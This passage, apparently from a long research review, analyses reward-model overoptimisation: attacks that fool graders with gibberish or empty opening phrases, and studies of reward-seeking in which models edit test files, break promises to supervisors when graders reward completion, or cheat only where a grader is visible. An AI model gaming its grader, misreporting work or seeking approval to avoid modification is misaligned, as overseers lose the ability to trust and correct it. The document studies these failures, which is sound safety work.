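Karwowski and colleagues generated the worlds and rewards at random and counted any decline, however small, so the 19.3% isn't a forecast for language models. They also derived a rule for stopping optimisation before the true reward falls. The developer needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below a threshold that depends on this limit. The rule prevented every decline, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment,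 because it has to stop as soon as any possible true reward within the limit might start to fall, even though most would still be rising.

### Poor scorers and hostile ones

An informal experiment on mathematical reasoning compared a merely poor scorer with one designed to do harm. A weak language model wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and a classifier learned to distinguish reasoning that led to right answers from reasoning that led to wrong ones. As n increased, picking the highest-scoring of n solutions often raised the share of right answers at first and then lowered it.

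For the hostile version, the experimenter subtracted a small multiple of the score from a much stronger classifier:

$$(1 - \epsilon)\, r_{\text{weak}} - \epsilon\, r_{\text{strong}}$$

When $\epsilon$ is small, the selector still mostly follows the weak classifier, but among solutions with similar weak-classifier scores, it picks those that the strong classifier labels wrong. The share of correct answers fell a lot before the weak classifier's score dropped noticeably.

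Near-ties make this possible. Suppose the five highest-scoring solutions have almost the same weak score, and each is independently right half the time. Choosing by the weak score gives a right answer half the time. A selector that recognises wrong answers will find a right one among the five 97% of the time, with almost no loss in weak score.

An ordinary reward model doesn't tend to choose the worst of several tied answers, so the hostile curve doesn't describe it. The experiment measures how much true quality can vary while the learned score stays nearly constant. The experimenter warned against reading more into it. Best-of-n leaves out much of what happens in training, and the hostility came from the formula, so it is unclear how hostile a scorer trained to imitate the weak one could be.

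### Checkable answers

Mathematics and programming also allow larger studies without a gold reward model. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, and scored them with six reward models. The chance that at least one of n answers is right grows quickly with n, but the accuracy of best-of-n often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell.

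Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a rough estimate of where the wrong answers start to win is

$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for correct ($c$) and wrong ($w$) answers. The estimate is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. With a lead of 1 point for correct answers and a standard deviation of 1:

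| Standard deviation for wrong answers | Estimated turning point $n^\star$ |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 270,000 |
| 1.25 | 3,000 |
| 1.3 | 260 |
| 1.5 | 7 |

Two reward models that look almost identical in ordinary tests could therefore have very different limits. The same analysis also allows other patterns. For example, accuracy could only rise, only fall, or fall and then recover.

In reinforcement learning, *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model that answered legal questions with known answers. Accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the learned score rose. On a set of 320 questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

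The KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007 nats, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. If the 0.007 figure is for whole answers, a tiny shift did great damage. But training software often logs KL divergence per token, in which case the divergence for a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats.

The size of the decline varies widely. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), judges scored answers against lists of criteria, and the test questions came from outside the training set. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 steps, while the learned score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keeping the checkpoint with the best learned score instead of the one with the best panel score lowered the panel score by less than 2%.

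A checker's approval is also weaker evidence of correctness on harder problems. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Then 99% of accepted answers are right if the model is right half the time, but only 9% are if it is right once in a thousand attempts. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked mathematical solutions that had passed a verifier, and found more false passes on problems where the model had needed more attempts. This compares different problems, so it doesn't show what happens as n increases on a single one.

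### Human ratings

In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used people's ratings as the measure of true quality. For summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, they calculated how the average human rating would change if high-scoring items gradually became more common. Their formula for the predicted gain, $Ad + Bd^2$, has the same form as the best-of-n formula from 2022, with $A$ in place of $\alpha$ and $B$ in place of $-\beta$.

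Here the formula is derived rather than chosen for its fit. $A$ depends on the correlation between the score and human ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, the first term predicts a gain of 0.22 standard deviations in human rating at 0.1 nats. $B$ corrects for how good the highest-scoring items actually are. Near the starting point, the approximation holds for a broad class of scores, whatever the cause of their errors, so a good fit there is weak evidence about why quality falls later.

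Predictions based on 30% of the items matched the human ratings of the rest better than predictions that used $A$ alone. But Choi and colleagues checked them only up to a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, about half that of choosing the better of two answers. They also warn that a negative $B$ means the gains are starting to level off, not that quality will eventually decline. When they trained a policy with DPO and scored it with a separate reward model, the gain was about half what the idealised calculation gave for the same KL divergence.

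## Whether harder search finds a different kind of failure

The smooth curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold scores are consistent with the distribution-shift view, since quality falls gradually as the policy moves away from its starting point. But an attacker can search for a reward model's mistakes more directly than best-of-n or ordinary training does. If that search finds much worse errors no further from the training data, distance from the data can't fully explain them.

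### What each view predicts

On the simplest version of the shift view, a scorer makes mistakes on unfamiliar inputs because they are unfamiliar. Random nonsense should then fool it about as often as nonsense that an optimiser has selected, and errors should grow gradually with distance from familiar inputs. On the adversarial view, direction should matter much more. In the earlier example of a scorer that responds to 10,000 irrelevant features, every answer is equally far from the average, but a random answer has an error of about 1 point and the worst answer has an error of 100.

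It also helps to check whether an input that fools one model fools a second one trained on the same data. If it does, the error is probably not an accident of the first model.

The two comparisons can refute only the claim that distance predicts damage, not the shift view in its broadest form, because an adversary's inputs are themselves a distribution shift.

### Three tests of models that grade reasoning

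*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three open process reward models for mathematics, which score each step of a solution as well as the whole. Two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance that a solution will succeed. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters looks for the first wrong step and gives a solution the score of its worst step. All scores run from 0 to 1.

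The first test involved no search. GPT-4o edited existing solutions, and Tiwari and colleagues measured how the two larger models' scores changed. Rewording, padding, shortening or reordering a solution changed its score by 0.04 at most on average. Edits that broke the reasoning should have cost far more, but often didn't. Attaching a solution to the wrong question lowered the average score by 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered it by 0.15 and 0.78. (The paper describes Skywork as the better of the two at noticing a wrong question, but these averages point the other way.)

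For the second test, Tiwari and colleagues used the models' gradients to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. They then added the same tokens to eight new ones.

| Scorer | Solutions used in the search | New solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.24 → 0.95 | 0.31 → 0.92 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.38 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.66 → 0.44 | 0.29 → 0.25 |

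The attack almost completely defeated the small Skywork model and barely affected the large one. On the Qwen model, it lowered the score it was meant to raise. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the Qwen model resists optimisation, but this is weak evidence of robustness because a search that ends below its starting score has failed. Eight solutions is also a very small sample.

The third test used ordinary reinforcement learning, with only the scores as feedback. It trained a small Qwen language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. With the small Skywork model as grader, the language model's average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With the Qwen grader, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence promising to solve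 it step by step, which contained no wrong step for the grader to penalise.

The Qwen grader withstood an attack that used its gradients but failed against a policy that had access only to its scores. This is probably because the gradient search had to keep the flawed solution, whose worst step continued to hold the score down, while the policy could leave the solution out. Tiwari and colleagues present their tests as a series of increasing pressure, but access to gradients and freedom to rewrite the answer are separate advantages, and the freedom to rewrite mattered more here.

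The policy was also too weak for the task. A policy that can solve almost none of the problems has few real improvements to make, so exploiting the grader is nearly its only way to a higher score. A stronger policy might have improved at the task first.

### How much of the gain was style

Tiwari and colleagues then checked what the policy trained on the small Skywork grader had learned. Its solutions to new problems scored 0.641 on average, up from 0.246 before training. When they had the solutions reworded without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

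Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% the content component. It can't be mostly better mathematics, since hardly any answers were right. They describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed, and that kind of elaboration would remain after rewording.

In the first test, rewording had lowered the score by only 0.01 or 0.02 points. A developer who relied on that result would have concluded that style hardly mattered. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the first used the larger Skywork model and this one used the smaller. But if the difference holds within a single model, optimisation exposed a dependence on style that doesn't show up with ordinary solutions.

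### Gibberish that outscores a good answer

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, moved the search outside natural language. They attacked two Skywork reward models with 8 billion parameters each, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2. They trained a language model as the attacker and gave it only the reward model's scores. A fixed substitution scrambled the attacker's text before it reached the reward model. The training did not include a KL penalty, which would have kept the attacker close to its starting point.

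Zhang and colleagues compared the gibberish that training had found with strings of randomly chosen tokens, scoring both with two different substitutions.

| | Llama reward model | Qwen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Optimised gibberish, first substitution | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Optimised gibberish, second substitution | 43.8 | 14.8 |

Between 93% and 100% of the optimised responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question, while random strings almost never did. Scrambling alone did not have this effect either, since the Llama model's text scored −18 on average with the second substitution before training.

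Random strings are about as far from ordinary answers as text can be, yet the reward models correctly scored them low, which contradicts the simplest distribution-shift view. Sampling more random strings would hardly have helped to find a high-scoring one. Among eight random strings for the same question, the Llama model's highest and lowest scores were typically less than 2 points apart, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6. If the scores were normally distributed, a random string would have to be over 30 standard deviations above average to match GPT-5's score.

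The errors didn't build up gradually with length. When Zhang and colleagues cut responses from the first substitution to seven eighths of their full length, the average score was about 7, compared with above 30 for the complete responses. Training had rewarded only complete responses, so there was no reason for the shortened ones to score well, but a developer who tested only shortened responses would have missed the problem.

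Distribution shift is still relevant. The reward model presumably learned nothing about such text, which made errors in its scores possible, and a search could then select the few errors that happened to produce very high scores.

An ordinary policy is unlikely to arrive at these particular strings. Even if the starting model gave each of the 2,048 tokens a generous 50% chance, a policy that always produced one such response would be about 1,400 nats from it, while Ackermann and colleagues' scale ends at 80 nats. A short exploit is much closer. If the starting model opens one answer in ten with a promise to solve the problem, and one in a thousand of those answers stops there, a policy that always gives that answer is only 9.2 nats away.

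### Which errors training can reach

An exploit's rarity has little effect in the exact formula for the KL-penalised policy. An output that is a million times rarer than another under the reference policy needs a reward only about $14\lambda$ higher to become equally likely. But the formula describes the end point of training, and a real run may stop long before it.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* studies the path that policy gradient takes, meaning training that repeatedly nudges the policy towards a higher average score. In its simplest setting, with one prompt and outputs that have nothing in common, the push on an output equals its current probability multiplied by its lead over the average score. A rare output therefore gets hardly any push, even if its score is excellent. Its probability $p$ grows at a rate of roughly $a p^2$, where $a$ is its lead, so the time it needs to become common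 is about

$$t \approx \frac{1}{a\,p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is its starting probability. An exploit that begins at one in a million takes about a thousand times as long as one that begins at one in a thousand.

Real outputs do have things in common, and then a rare output can become more likely when training rewards similar, more frequent ones. The paper proves a guarantee that covers this case too. Suppose the learned and true rewards differ by at most $\Delta$, and only on a set of outputs $Z$. Training on either reward for a time $T$ gives policies within a total variation distance $\epsilon$ of each other if

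$$\pi_0(Z) \;\le\; \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $B$ is the largest size of any output's feature vector. With $B = \Delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the mis-scored outputs must start below about one in a million for $T = 1$, and below about four in 100 billion for $T = 2$. The protection is real but runs out quickly, at least as far as this theorem can guarantee.

This plausibly explains why training so often finds stylistic shortcuts. Ordinary answers already vary in length, confidence and formatting, so a policy can learn from frequent examples that a little more of some feature raises the score, and then keep adding it. It can't gradually learn to produce a high-scoring string of gibberish in this way if nothing it writes resembles that string.

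Other errors hardly matter, because training usually makes an output rarer if its score is below the policy's starting average, whether or not that score is right. An error can even help. Suppose the best output is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the rest −1. If the mediocre output is much more common at first, a policy trained on the true values can concentrate on it and stall there for a long time. If the mediocre output is wrongly scored −1, the policy moves straight to the best one.

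The theory assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and a policy much simpler than a language model. When the paper tested how well accuracy predicts which reward model trains the best language model, the theory helped only modestly. Ignoring errors on low-scoring outputs usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to errors on improbable outputs didn't consistently help, so an output's rarity may be a poor guide to how much harm an error on it does in practice.

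Coding experiments give another reason for caution. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which a language model could exploit a known loophole in the tests that graded its programs. They noted when the model first used the loophole in at least half of its attempts. Runs in which the model used it more often at the start didn't always reach this point sooner, and in some runs the model rarely used it at first but discovered and adopted it quickly. Learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem all affected the timing. The model could learn the loophole on one problem and use it on others, which has no equivalent in the single-prompt theory.

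### What ordinary training has found

Training that was not intended as an attack has produced failures much cruder than a change of style. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one discovered when a training run collapsed. A large Qwen model judged the policy's answers by comparing them with reference solutions. The policy started to reply with headings and opening phrases that contained no answer, and the judge often accepted them. Responses shrank to under 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged.

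Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses of this kind, some only a punctuation mark, to other judges. On questions from many subjects, the original judge wrongly accepted them 51% of the time on average, compared with 66% for a Llama model of similar size, 10% for GPT-4o and under 1% for Claude 4. The weakness wasn't unique to one model. Tiwari and colleagues' policy also learned to produce almost the same kind of opening sentence, against a grader that worked quite differently.

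Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared the failures that arose in training with those a deliberate attack could produce. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, with a small language model rechecking any answer that a rule-based program had rejected. Fine-tuning this checker raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 iterations of training with the fine-tuned checker, the policy began to exploit it with single symbols and long runs of meaningless text. Nothing similar happened with the original checker.

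Attacks on the two checkers would not have predicted this difference. Answers made of empty symbols fooled the original 24% of the time and the fine-tuned version 30%. Gibberish fooled the original 21% of the time and the fine-tuned version 11%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original. That explanation seems incomplete, since the same kind of policy exploited the fine-tuned version. Chance may have played a part.

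A third checker, which gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted such answers at most 0.2% of the time, and training didn't exploit it. An attack therefore seems to be the stricter test, since training exploited only one of the two checkers that were vulnerable to attack. Three checkers are too few to establish a rule, but related results point the same way. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies did better when developers had trained the reward model to withstand attacks.

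Training can also find an exploit that works by overwhelming the judge. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code until the language model judging it wrongly approved the result.

### A control from drug design

None of these experiments fully separates errors peculiar to one scorer from errors that come from its data. Chemists had designed a test for this several years earlier. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) examined programs that design molecules to maximise a learned score, the predicted chance that a molecule acts on a particular protein.

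They split the known molecules for each protein in half and trained three random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each forest scores a molecule by the share of its trees that predict the molecule will be active.

| Model | Training data | Random seed | What a gap from the first model suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation model | First half | First | – |
| Model control | First half | Different | The search exploited accidents of one model |
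| Data control | Second half | – | The search exploited quirks of one sample |

Only the optimisation model guided the search. Renz and colleagues used three proteins and three quite different search methods, with ten runs of each combination. The optimisation score consistently rose further than either control score. The data control score sometimes levelled off or fell while the optimisation score kept rising. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, the gap was larger for the data control than for the model control, so quirks of the data contributed more than those of the model.

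Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting both kinds of bias, and recommended stopping once the control scores level off.

### The models had disagreed from the start

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, noticed that a gap between the models' scores after optimisation is evidence of exploitation only if the models would normally agree about molecules with such high scores. This agreement had been assumed but not tested.

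To check, they held out 10% of the molecules in each dataset, trained the three models on the rest and compared the models' scores on the held-out molecules. Even without optimisation, the optimisation model's and the data control's scores for the highest-scoring molecules differed by about 0.3 on average. For the protein EGFR, the data control gave less than 0.2 to molecules that the optimisation model scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

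The optimiser's curse predicts such a gap. In the earlier Gaussian example, where quality and noise vary equally, only half of the gain in score is real. A second scorer with its own independent noise would show only that half, even though ordinary noise is the only source of error.

Langevin and colleagues therefore worked out what the control scores should be if the search did nothing except favour high scores. Let $P_t(s)$ be the share of molecules with optimisation score $s$ at step $t$, and let $\mathbb{E}_0[c \mid s]$ be the average control score of ordinary molecules with that score. Then

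$$\text{expected control score} \;=\; \sum_s P_t(s)\;\mathbb{E}_0[c \mid s]$$

The control scores during optimisation did not fall below the calculated range, so the disagreement that existed before optimisation was enough to explain the gap.

They also ran the search in two cases where the models agreed beforehand. One used a new dataset, and the other used an old one with random forests less prone to fitting noise. This time the control scores followed the optimisation score closely.

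The reply is convincing about the missing baseline but less so about the cause. The original datasets had 667 to 842 molecules, so the 10% set aside for EGFR was about 84 molecules, of which perhaps four were active. Langevin and colleagues added close variants to get smoother estimates, but variants aren't independent evidence. They also split each pair of similar molecules in the new dataset between the two halves, which makes the halves alike and the data control less likely to detect quirks of either. In both reruns, they started the search from molecules like those in the training data, whereas Renz and colleagues started from a general collection. They say that starting elsewhere builds in a distribution shift, so the better results may partly come from removing it. They also acknowledge that the search may still exploit biases.

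### What this means for reward-model experiments

The baseline calculation cannot flag best-of-n selection, a limitation that matters for language models. Best-of-n changes an output's probability only according to its rank, so for a given prompt, the mix of outputs at each score stays the same and the observed control score always matches the expected one. In Gans's example, best-of-100 greatly reduces true quality but would still pass, because output C was just as overrated before selection.

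The models can therefore have disagreed before the search began, and the search can still exploit their disagreement. The baseline tests only whether the optimiser has found outputs that are worse than ordinary outputs with the same score. Reinforcement learning can find such outputs because it can change the mix of outputs at a given score.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to this control for reward models. It reports that reward models trained on the same data but with different random seeds often disagree about unfamiliar outputs, and that they disagree more as a policy trains against one of them. By Langevin and colleagues' argument, this increase alone doesn't show that training found a new kind of error, since the models may always have disagreed more about high-scoring outputs. To check, one would need to compare the trained policy's outputs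 with ordinary outputs that score equally high, which may take a very large sample.

The choice of control model also matters. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built from the same pretraining run shared some of the tendency to overrate the winning output, so a control that starts from the same pretrained model will miss those shared errors.

Neither *Reward Under Attack* nor *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* includes a held-out control. Their most extreme outputs are plainly bad, so the missing control leaves only the cause of the failure in doubt. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, attacked their two reward models separately and don't report whether the gibberish found against one also fools the other. A baseline would help more with the elaborate solutions that scored 0.472 after rewording, because it could show whether the grader already overrated ordinary wrong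 solutions of that kind or whether training had produced a worse failure.

Agreement between models would still not prove that an output is good. In Langevin and colleagues' reruns, the control models gave high scores to molecules that chemists would reject, some with repeated rings and long chains unlike any real drug. The same could happen with language models. If Zhao and colleagues had used the Llama judge as a control for the Qwen judge, it would have accepted the empty answers even more often than the Qwen judge did.

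## Whether trained systems come to aim at their grader

Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to answer every mathematics problem with one sentence promising to solve it. Such sentences scored highly and training made them more common, so the policy could have learned this without any notion of a grader. But a system that understood the grader might have chosen the same sentence deliberately, and the output alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

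### Selection, habit and aim

Best-of-n sampling selects among a policy's answers without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning builds habits into the policy, such as writing at length or sounding confident, which can exploit a grader's errors even if nothing in the policy represents the grader. A more capable policy might represent its grader and choose outputs that it predicts the grader will score highly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. They treat it as a matter of degree, and a model may do it on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

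A trained system is an adversary in the ordinary sense only if it seeks reward. FAR AI's analysis of ability and incentive used the term more broadly, so that gradient descent can be the adversary.

Suppose a grader overrates long answers, and developers replace it with one that penalises length. Best-of-n sampling immediately starts to pick shorter answers. A policy with a habit of writing long answers keeps writing them until further training removes the habit. A reward-seeker shortens its answers as soon as it learns about the change. This looks like a successful repair, but the reward-seeker can then look for weaknesses in the new grader.

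Reward-seeking is a problem for the argument that fresh labels can keep up with a fragile reward model, because that argument assumes a policy moves gradually from familiar outputs to exploits. A reward-seeker that has read the grading script may work out a rare exploit and use it on its first attempt. A KL penalty may not help either, because the exploit adds little or no KL divergence if the reference policy already seeks reward. Label errors are also as useful to a reward-seeker as reward model errors, since it only needs a high score.

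Christiano (2026), who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training methods already produce models that want high scores. He adds that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker behaves exactly like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. A prompt in which the grader rewards something the developers don't want doesn't reliably distinguish the two models, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

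Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore changed models' beliefs by training them on invented documents. They took two copies of the same model and gave each a large collection of fake news articles, memos and papers. In the first collection, OpenAI's graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second collection swaps the two preferences. Both copies then write code, and the measure is the difference in how often they use comprehensions:

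$$R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each group prefers, not how AI systems respond, so they contain no AI behaviour for the models to imitate.

The documents need to give the two groups conflicting preferences. When Højmark and colleagues described only one authority's preference, models often assumed that the others agreed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and used comprehensions.

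They checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

The main experiment used four checkpoints from one training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues made 36 versions of each checkpoint, covering three points of coding style, every pairing of four authorities, and both directions of conflict. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gaps between authorities changed comparatively little. Those gaps would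 probably have widened too if later checkpoints had become better at absorbing documents in general.

The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations but weaker and mixed on the other two. The features, such as list comprehensions, were also too trivial to harm anyone. Højmark and colleagues therefore ran a version about honesty, in which a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and others described the reverse.

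| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it had read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little, perhaps because the model already assumed it did. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model keep its promise, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

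These results come from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on documents may also have changed the models in unmeasured ways. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the recipe repeatedly before it worked reliably, so if another model showed no gap, it would be hard to tell whether the model or the method was responsible. A bias in the documents towards the grader could inflate every gap, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints.

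### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Let $s(y)$ be 1 for outputs that show some trait and 0 for the rest, and let $w$ be the density ratio between the policy after a training update and the policy before it. Since $w$ averages 1, the change in how common the trait is equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w\,s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(w, s)$$

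This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If training makes high-reward outputs more common, a trait that tends to accompany high reward will spread, whether or not the trait causes the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this in a simplified setting where reward depended on an action's quality, and a separate trait was correlated with that quality. Positively correlated traits spread and negatively correlated ones declined, but a trait that no action displayed could not spread or decline.

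Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make traits more or less common. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. By the earlier estimate for policy gradient, a pattern with a starting probability of $p_0$ and a lead of $a$ needs about $1/(a p_0)$ of training to become common. Suppose $K$ environments share the training equally. A shortcut that works in only one of them, with a starting probability of $q_0$, gets $1/K$ of the training and needs a total of about $K/(a q_0)$. Reward-seeking works in all of them and needs $1/(a p_0)$, so it becomes common first if

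$$K > \frac{q_0}{p_0}$$

In the toy model that *Physics of RL* studies, training on enough different environments can compensate for a low starting probability of reward-seeking. If each shortcut is a thousand times as common as reward-seeking at the start, the shortcuts win with ten environments and reward-seeking wins with ten thousand, provided that training lasts long enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line when the number of environments and the starting probability are plotted on logarithmic scales.

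The calculation assumes that reward-seeking earns as much as the local shortcut in every environment. It also assumes that practice at reward-seeking in one environment transfers fully to the others, that shortcuts don't transfer at all, and that the starting policy already seeks reward occasionally. Real training will only partly meet these conditions.

The calculation also omits another general strategy, trying to do what the user asked, which gets just as much reward wherever the grader is accurate. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for, so the share of flawed environments may matter more than their variety. The o3 results don't settle this, because the checkpoints differed in training length and nobody varied the mix of environments separately.

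### When cheating spreads and when it stays put

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models for a further test. Both had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the files that tested their programs. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, but the cheating models followed the grader's supposed preference for comprehensions more than the original models did. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Learning to edit test files wouldn't by itself make a model follow its grader's preference about how lists are written.

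Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that apparently harmless shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this can develop into deception. Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in training.

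The spread seems to depend on how the cheating is framed during training. Developers can reduce it by telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, so that the rewarded behaviour no longer conflicts with the instructions. This method is called inoculation prompting. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still leave undesirable behaviour.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts a similar exception. Owain Evans and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code became malicious in general, for example by suggesting that a bored user take random expired medicines. Training a model to write insecure code for a user's cybersecurity class didn't have this effect.

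The clearest case of misbehaviour staying confined to graded tasks is a 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten, the resulting "Hacker Opus" readily cheated on benchmarks, but it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet unless it was told in the prompt that its work would be graded and the environment contained a clearly visible grader.

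OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a milder contrast, in which models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, since one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. The difference may be partly due to what the model thinks the test is measuring.

Containment is reassuring for people who use these models outside graded tasks. One fear about reward-seekers is that nothing ties their behaviour to the developers' wishes when no grader is present, but Hacker Opus apparently went back to behaving well without one. Containment is much less reassuring for anyone who relies on a learned objective, because the cheating remains in training and testing.

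### Shortcuts that represent no grader

The writer Nostalgebraist, whose argument Astral Codex Ten summarises, distinguishes reflexes from goal-seeking. Claude's clickbait phrasing is a reflex, since it persists however often a user objects, whereas an elaborate hack is goal-seeking because it takes planning over many steps. While using two models reputed to hack benchmarks for everyday work, Nostalgebraist saw plenty of annoying habits but no elaborate deception. Nostalgebraist suggests that reflexes carry over from training to ordinary use and goal-seeking doesn't.

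A sceptic could argue that the hacks themselves are reflexes too. A visible grading script may set off a learned routine for cheating, much as a question about share prices sets off a clickbait opening. Hacker Opus fits this account about as well as it fits reward-seeking. Habit is also enough to explain many of the failures described earlier, including long answers and empty opening phrases.

The o3 results are harder to explain in this way. The two copies of the late checkpoint had the same training history and faced the same task, so a fixed routine should have appeared in both. Instead, the model's behaviour followed whichever preference the documents attributed to the grader. A shortcut that can do this must contain some information about the grader's preference, which makes it unclear how the shortcut differs from a representation of the grader.

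Measurements of models' internal activity also suggest that the shortcut account is incomplete. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents more hackable and less hackable environments differently. When Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to oppose its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

A model can aim at its grader without having a single, consistent picture of it. Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, says that models don't always have a grader in mind, but that in enough environments they reason about a literal grader and search for it. A model also doesn't have to value reward for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For instance, a model might seek approval only to avoid modification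 and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish such a model from one that values reward for its own sake, because it would follow the grader's preferences just as closely while the grader had power over it.

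## Whether a learned objective can be repaired as fast as it is exploited

The value of repairing a grader depends on how many other errors the repair removes along with the one that prompted it, whether the policy aims at the grader or has only picked up habits that exploit it.

On the distribution-shift view, repair is likely to keep pace with exploitation, because labelling the policy's current outputs should make the reward model accurate again. But if the problem is adversarial, the repaired model has errors of its own, which the next round of optimisation will exploit.

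### New labels in every round

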